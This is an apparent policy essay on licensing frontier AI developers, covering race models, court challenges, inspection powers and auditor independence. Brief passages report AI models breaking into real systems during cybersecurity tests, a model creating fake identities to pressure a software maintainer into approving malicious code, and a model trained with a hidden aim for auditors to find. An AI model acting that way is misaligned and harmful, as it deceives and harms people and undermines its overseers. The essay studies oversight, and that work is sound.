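Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e. With μ = 1, their rules give a more hopeful result for two teams with different values of e. If one team has e = 0 and the other e = 1, the first takes full precautions and the second chooses an s of about 0.82. The chance of disaster is about 12 percent, compared with 50 percent if both had e = 1. The teams still behave differently under competition, although the hostile team wins two races in three. But the difference is harder to see because the hostile team's precautions depend on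 its rival. It chooses 0.82 against a careful team and 0.5 against a hostile one, so an authority that judged it by its precautions would partly be judging its competitor.

The model also implies that a test could make the race safer without being accurate. With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from five teams to four raises every remaining team's s from 0.2 to 0.25, whichever team leaves. Wrongly refusing a team a license would therefore make the race a little safer, as would excluding a team at random.

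Profit-seekers don't always race, either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and would lose all of it in a disaster. When the risk is low, both develop as fast as they can. When it is high enough, racing stops being an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last. A company could therefore look reckless one year and responsible the next while still caring only about profit.

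*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a game. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices, but their first moves helped to predict later ones. Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and companies may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

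Some of Anthropic's precautions depend on what its rivals do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise that applies when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

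Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also improve safety. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company, but it is plausible where talented researchers are scarce. Seeing a company adopt such a practice wouldn't help the authority judge whether it puts safety first, because a profit-first company would copy the practice to hire people.

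### What a court would ask

A company that lost a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would sue, and its lawyers would probably argue first that the test was too vague. American courts can strike down a rule if people can't tell what it requires or officials can apply it however they like. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* (1957), the Supreme Court remarked that "good moral character" could be defined "in an almost unlimited number of ways". *A Higher Bar*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes early character rules for lawyers as loosely enforced, often idiosyncratic and sometimes discriminatory.

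Courts don't always strike down vague standards. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld New York's requirement that new lawyers have "character and general fitness", partly because the state had long given the phrase a narrower meaning. "Puts safety before profit" has no such history, so Congress would have to define it, for instance by listing what officials may consider, as the British Parliament did for financial firms.

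The second objection, that directors may have a legal duty to put profit first, is weaker than it sounds. Under Delaware law, directors of an ordinary company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the directors of Craigslist couldn't run a for-profit company purely for the good of its users. But courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make honestly and with care, and no duty to shareholders allows a company to break the law for profit. If a company needs a licence to operate, keeping that licence is also in its shareholders' interest.

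The conflict arises only when the authority wants directors to give up more profit than the rules require. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, have more freedom to do this because they must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. A test that gave much weight to this freedom would favour those two companies over Meta and Google, whatever any of the four did.

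Finally, a court would review the reasons for a refusal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges set aside federal decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, they also interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. They can also reject a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Department's explanation for it seemed contrived. An AI company that was refused a license soon after quarrelling with the administration would surely cite that case.

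The authority could cite as precedent a 1983 nuclear case, in which the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But predicting a chief executive's behaviour is not really a scientific judgement. The company's lawyers would also ask how often the test had been wrong before, and five applicants would be too few to tell.

### Judging conduct against a fixed standard

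Most of these problems shrink if the authority stops judging companies' motives and judges what they do. It could, for example, require security of a certain strength, completed tests before any use of a model and prompt reports of incidents. It would license every company that meets the standard and refuse or penalise those that don't.

Imitation then matters much less. A company that copies a careful rival's interview answers deceives the authority, but one that copies the rival's security makes its own models harder to steal. The authority now wants pooling, with every company meeting the standard, and a large V helps because companies will pay a great deal to keep a valuable licence. Directors can tell shareholders that they had no choice, and judges can compare what the company did with what the rule required.

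A common standard also deals with the race more directly than choosing virtuous companies does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research, starting from an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three limit the share of computing power they use to make models more capable, following a common standard, the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit. These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts, but the comparison is a good argument for binding every developer.

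Amodei's legislative proposals take this form. He wants risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier AI. Officials could enforce all five without judging his character.

The authority loses foresight about companies that haven't yet been tempted. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed the existing safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but that this "may not remain true for higher capability levels". An authority that had watched Anthropic's conduct until then would have learned only how it behaved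 while the cost of safeguards was reasonable. Anthropic did announce the change before the more expensive safeguards fell due, but a less open company could have kept a perfect record until the day it broke the rule.

Character tests for lawyers have the same problem. *Bar Character Test Seen As Vital Despite Flaws*, a news article, reports that officials judge law graduates before they have faced the stresses of practice, while most misconduct comes in middle age. Even a probationary period would probably end too soon. An AI developer could likewise comply for years while the rules cost it 1 percent of revenue, and the authority still would not know whether the developer would comply if they cost 30 percent.

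A fixed standard also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. When a new danger appears, a safety-first company might deal with it without being told to, whereas a profit-first company would wait for the standard to change.

The authority could still use evidence of priorities in less drastic ways than refusing a licence. Levin suggested that lawyers with worrying records could carry extra malpractice insurance or be admitted conditionally. An AI authority could license every developer that meets the standard and inspect the ones with worrying records more often. In the first example, the 12 careful companies that the test wrongly flags would then face more inspections instead of closing down, and the eight profit-first companies that it misses would still have to meet the standard.

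## What the authority must be able to inspect

Even an authority that judges companies only by their conduct has to find out what they do. The weakest way is to read what a company publishes, and the strongest is to keep an inspector on site. Between these, the authority can require unredacted filings, demand documents, interview people under oath, get access to models and test records, and enter the premises.

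The bills of 2026 focus on models, but a model's test result is the same whether the company's managers asked for the test or tried to stop it. Board minutes and records of release decisions are much better evidence of priorities, because they show what people at the company knew, what they recommended and what following their advice would have cost.

### Published reports

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on publication. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the logic, companies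 design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Ziosi also counts Illinois, with its SB 315, among the states with a similar framework. California and New York don't require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, so their laws don't create a licensing system.

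Officials can tell from published reports whether a company keeps its public promises, at least when the promises are clear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework was published, but the framework wasn't enough to settle the dispute. An official would need the emails of OpenAI's staff to learn whether they had read the rule this way before the launch or only after someone complained.

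### Unredacted filings

A company also decides what goes into its published reports. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version included doubts that the public version left out. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. An authority that can inspect both versions can check whether a company is more candid in its internal reports than in its published ones.

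Under SB 53, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but they must keep the full versions for five years. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. The companies that signed the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI promised the European Commission unredacted access to their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

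*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives some idea of what an outsider can learn from a full report alone. The three reviewers, who work at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.

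Anthropic had argued in a report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

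The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict of low risk did not change. But the examples are more relevant to Anthropic's priorities than the verdict is, because Anthropic has to pay for the staff and computing power that monitoring requires, whereas a model's limited abilities cost it nothing.

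The right to ask follow-up questions also helps. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. But the company writes every filing and answer, so a reader who has only those can't tell what its staff considered and left out.

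### Demands for documents

If officials can demand documents, they can choose what to read. They could ask for the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch, the safety team's draft and final recommendations, and the messages sent between those two versions. From these they could learn whether managers knew about a problem when they decided to go ahead, which is about the best evidence of a company's priorities that documents can provide.

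Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to hand over their technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance with the EU AI Act, and to fine those that refuse. The Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the Commission could argue that it needs the minutes of meetings where directors discussed those risks. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

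A company would probably resist inspection, as Facebook did when the European Commission, in a competition case, demanded every internal document that matched a long list of search terms. Facebook objected that the terms would sweep up irrelevant and private material. The EU's General Court made the Commission view the most private documents in a secure data room, then ruled in the Commission's favour in 2023. The dispute took about three years, in which time an AI developer could release several generations of models.

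American officials mostly get internal company documents by investigating or suing. California's attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, and the lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November should let the state's lawyers demand emails and question executives under oath. A licensing authority would need the same powers before any harm happens.

The authority can inspect only the records that developers keep. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to record how they trade risk against other goals, and why. It cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formally correct procedures. A company can overlook such facts much more easily if nobody has to write them down.

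People who expect an inspector to read their messages may write less. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employee chats it had a duty to keep for a lawsuit, many of which were set to delete automatically after a day. A licence could require a signed record of each release decision, including the objections, and treat a missing record as a breach. Staff could still have the real argument in private, but they would then have to sign a false account of it, and many people who would delete a chat would hesitate to do that.

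### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got considerably more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

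Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or three times. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

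The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

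Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit. If the redacted pages contained advice on automating AI research, publishing them would help every competitor speed up, which anyone worried about a race should want to avoid. That justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a public authority. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

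METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as a shortage of staff time. Secrecy alone would be an odd reason, because Anthropic had already published its own figures on how it allocates computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Whatever the reason, the company was able to call off an outside check of a number that bears directly on its priorities.

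Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had complained in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The dropped check is a fair example of this. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A licensing authority could require the check and suspend the licence of a company that refused.

Companies' willingness to disclose information also seems to depend on its subject. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* omitted no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Evidence that a model misbehaves may embarrass its developer, but it is of little use to competitors, who could gain far more from evidence of how the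 developer speeds up its research. I therefore expect companies to fight hardest over records of budgets, computing power and plans, which are also where an authority would look for evidence of their priorities.

### Interviews and protected reports

Some pressure on staff leaves no written record, such as when a manager tells a tester in person that the launch date is fixed, and the authority can learn of it only through interviews. Lying under oath is a crime, so sworn interviews help the authority and also give nervous employees an excuse to tell the truth. Lawyers learned a good deal from Crown's executives this way after years of routine reviews had failed.

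The authority's chance of learning about misconduct depends on who picks the witnesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team has 50 members and five of them know that a manager suppressed a test result. If officials interview 15 members at random, they have an 85 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If each of the five has only a one in three chance of disclosing the suppression when interviewed, the officials' chance of hearing about it falls to 41 percent. Interviewing all 50 raises that chance to 87 percent. If the company picks the 15, it could easily leave out all five, which would reduce the chance to zero.

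There is some evidence that what staff say about safety is informative. In a 2014 study, Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed 2,876 workers at American nuclear plants and found that plants whose workers rated the safety culture more highly tended to do better on several measures of performance. The relationship was far from perfect, and no plant's licence depended on the answers. Since about 2011, the Dutch central bank has gone further by sending psychologists to interview bankers and watch board meetings, so that supervisors can see whether anyone contradicts the chairman. An AI authority could do the same. Board members would presumably behave better than usual while a psychologist was watching, but they would have to keep this up at every meeting.

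Staff can also come forward without being asked. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In health care, where whistleblowers are legally entitled to a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

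SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. A product engineer who heard a vice-president order the testers to finish early might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law, but cutting tests short is often legal.

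In a 2024 open letter, current and former AI company employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protection doesn't help them much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. A licence would partly fix this by making more kinds of carelessness a violation. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

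Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal law protect employees and contractors who report in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. This protection is wider than SB 53's and would cover the product engineer. An authority judging priorities would also want a right to report that managers had overruled or ignored safety staff, even if this broke no rule.

### Models and test records

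The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint experts to do so, when documents are not enough to check compliance or when it needs to investigate serious risks. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. This power dates from August 2026, like the Commission's other enforcement powers over these models. Officials can use it to check whether a developer described its model honestly, which is relevant to any fitness test.

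Records of earlier tests can reveal more about the developer than a final score can. An official can see when a test failed, how many times the company repeated it, and whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards. If a model failed four times and passed on the fifth, and the company reported only the fifth result, an official could find the four failures in the test log.

Preparing records for an outsider can uncover problems even before the outsider reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff putting together material for METR in August noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. The company then searched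 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first scan appears to have been done in good faith, but Anthropic looked again only because it was preparing records for an outsider.

Developers already say they would accept access of this kind. Anthropic wants the law to give an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report, the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Anthropic lists questions about models, the likelihood of catastrophe and safeguards, but doesn't mention board minutes, launch decisions or pay. An evaluator who wanted to know why the company had released a model in March instead of May would therefore have no clear right to ask.

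### Entering the building, and staying

Competition officials in Europe can arrive at a company without warning, copy its files, seal its rooms and ask staff to explain what they find. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no comparable right. A surprise visit can show whether a company has handed over everything it was supposed to, which a demand for documents cannot. At an AI developer, inspectors would need to log in to the company's internal messages and the system that assigns computing power, since a walk through a data centre would mostly show them racks of servers.

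American law makes surprise visits harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the Court counted only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of an AI licence, or authorise warrants that don't require suspicion of a crime. Either way, it would have to say what inspectors may look at, since courts dislike open-ended searches.

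The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules have long required owners to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and to make sure staff don't warn one another that an inspector is coming. A resident inspector at an AI developer could see how the company behaves in an ordinary week and, more usefully, in the week before a deadline. She could notice that the safety team had stopped attending the launch meeting, which nobody would put in a filing.

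The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though their job would be to test models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already given six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, while keeping the power to require some redactions. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so a government could do the same at all of them with 30 people. Cost therefore isn't a serious objection, but it might be hard to find 30 people who understand frontier AI and will work for a government salary.

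### Secrets, weights and lawyers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are weaker when inspection is confidential. Federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law. But an official who has spent a year reading about a developer's training methods will still remember them when a competitor offers her a job.

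Stolen model weights would be worse. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run it without its safeguards. Every outside organisation that holds sensitive material is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. An authority can avoid most of this danger by testing models on the developer's own machines, and very little of the evidence about priorities, such as bonus schemes, requires access to the weights.

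Officials can also cause accidents when they test models themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Reading a company's minutes carries no such risk, so an authority that wants to know the company's priorities has another reason to start there.

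Legal privilege is the hardest problem to reduce, because it protects exactly the conversations an authority would want to read. A company should be able to ask its lawyers whether a launch would break the law without giving the answer to its regulator, because otherwise managers might stop asking. But privilege is easy to abuse. In its search monopoly case, the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails and add a token request for advice, so that the emails would look privileged. Google denied wrongdoing, and in 2024 the judge declined to punish it, though he criticized its efforts to avoid a paper trail.

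American privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a tester would still have to say what she found even if she had first reported it to the legal department. Privilege is narrower in EU competition investigations, where the Commission can read advice from a company's in-house lawyers because the EU's highest court doesn't consider them independent enough of their employer. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. An AI law could do the same for developers, which would remove one honest reason to refuse the authority. It could also require the safety team to send its recommendation on each release straight to the board, with a copy for the authority, before any lawyer edits it.

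## Who does the auditing, and who pays

The power to read a company's minutes and test logs is of little use if an auditor is reluctant to report what they contain. An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Some plans from late 2026 would have developers hire auditors of their own choice. Others would require them to use government-approved private bodies or accept evaluators sent by a government.

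### Auditors whom the company hires

The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Each of the six signatories has promised the Super Intelligence Force that it will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan reports that the White House published this deadline on 3 December, so the companies had four weeks to find one. None of the commitments Stan lists obliges a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public. If the findings are bad, the company's own board decides what to do about them.

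AI developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Companies in other industries also choose and pay the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

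Refusing payment from AI companies makes an auditor only partly independent of them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access, which they can withdraw.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would make annual audits compulsory, but the developer would still hire the auditor. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) marks up the blueprint in detail and points out that the auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. The auditor also wouldn't check whether the developer's public report is complete or its redactions are justified.

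### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outsider. The plants chose and paid private firms to do most of the audits.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

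In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

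Under the old rules, auditors reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit when the re-checks found them above it. Many of these false passes were reported as just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. The new rules cut false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement came from the same firms reporting more truthfully, rather than from finding more honest auditors, because accurate reports no longer lost them business.

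Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and mostly at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the penalties. The regulator saved its harshest ones, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so honest audits mainly changed behavior at plants that risked severe penalties.

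The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

### Applying the experiment to five developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, and frontier AI is very different from a Gujarati textile mill. Still, the old system is a useful warning because it failed despite having certified auditors, limits on their workload, compulsory rotation and a penalty for lying. An AI law that certified auditors but let developers choose and pay them would have much the same design.

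An authority could easily copy central payment by collecting a fee from each developer and paying the auditors itself. Random assignment would work less well. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can competently audit a frontier developer, each will soon be assigned the same developer again, and may hope for other work from it in the meantime. Assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor over a bad report, which is a large part of its value.

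The threat of losing its certificate also deters an auditor less when auditors are scarce. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because an indictment might have destroyed the firm and left only three. An AI authority with three approved auditors would hesitate to revoke a certificate for the same reason.

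AI audits differ most from the Gujarat audits in how they can be re-checked. There are so few AI developers that an authority could afford to re-check every audit instead of a fifth of them. But in Gujarat the second team measured the same chemicals with the same equipment. Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so two honest evaluators could reach different results. A finding about a company's priorities is even harder to check. An auditor who wants to keep a client can write that managers "generally" listen to the safety team, and a re-check won't prove that false.

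An authority could re-check the factual parts of an audit, such as how many tests failed and how many employees the auditor interviewed. It could also plant a fault to test the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers did something similar by training a model with a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, did not. An authority could give each auditor a model like this and tie part of the fee to the result. This would test the auditor's technical skill, but not its ability to recognize reckless management.

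### Private bodies with government approval

Under the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and supervise the independent verification organisations that check AI developers, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to retain one permanently. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time.

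But the developer would apparently still pick the organisation from the approved list, and presumably pay it. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, so an assessor who wanted to be generous easily could be.

If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model. The Office of Representative Trahan describes no similar duty when precautions are inadequate but disaster isn't imminent. If developers respond to penalties as the Gujarat plants did, they will try hard to avoid a finding of imminent danger but do much less to fix the ordinary neglect that might lead to one.

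A separate annual audit would cover a wider group of developers, those spending at least $1 billion on AI. More people would see its findings, since the developer would have to publish a redacted report and the government would receive it too. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether verification organisations were independent of the AI industry. The drafters evidently saw that independence could be a problem, but they chose to monitor it rather than stop developers from choosing their own verifiers.

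European rules for medical devices show how approval can fail. Manufacturers choose a private body from a government-approved list and pay it to inspect them. The German company TÜV Rheinland inspected the French breast implant maker PIP for years and announced its visits in advance. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before each visit. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, which was true, but announcing the visits had made the deception easier.

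The MONITOR Act makes release depend on approval, so a verification organisation's favourable report would matter far more to a developer than it does under a disclosure law. If developers could choose their own assessor, they would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient one.

Anthropic has proposed measures against this kind of "evaluator shopping". It has a commercial interest in preventing it as well as a public one, because a developer that pays for a tough evaluation is at a disadvantage if its rivals can find an easy one.

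Developers can benefit from shopping for an evaluator even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each evaluator has a 30 percent chance of missing the danger. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 30 percent chance of a pass. If it can quietly try four evaluators and submit the best report, and their errors are independent, its chance rises to 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). To prevent this, a law could make developers register each evaluation before it starts, send the authority every report, and ask permission before dismissing an evaluator. But unless someone else assigns the evaluator, developers could still ask evaluators about their methods before registering and choose the one whose tests their model is likely to pass.

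### The case for government staff, and the case against

Khan questions whether a private auditing industry is needed. Governments use private assessors when there is too much work for officials. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for US government use, relies on them for this reason. With about five frontier developers, the volume is low, so government assessment could be quicker to set up than a certified private industry that doesn't yet exist. It would also avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own assessor and keep the work close to classified knowledge of weapons.

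The SAFE AI Act draft takes this approach, so a developer would neither choose its evaluators nor be able to sack them.

Khan observes that most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked at frontier companies. Special hiring rules would let the government recruit them faster, she says, but would not close the salary gap. By her account, an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and paying thirty evaluators $1 million each would take less than a third of that. The harder problem is political, because Congress would have to let a civil servant earn more than twice the president's $400,000 salary.

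Developers could cover the cost without gaining control over the evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and they can't take their reactors to another regulator. But government staff can be as accommodating as private auditors if companies can choose among them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks and was funded by their fees. A Senate investigation later found that the office had been far too deferential to Washington Mutual, its biggest source of fees, before that bank failed in 2008.

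Speed is another objection. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each evaluation takes a team four weeks. Three teams could manage those 120 weeks of work if the models arrived evenly, but the government would need five if all the developers wanted to launch in the same month. If the law covered every version a company uses internally, there could be hundreds of evaluations. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors might then be reasonable.

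OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the evaluators were busiest, and suggests giving them a limited extension instead. Developers can fairly complain about open-ended delays, but automatic permission would also give a company a reason to submit its most worrying model when other companies were submitting theirs.

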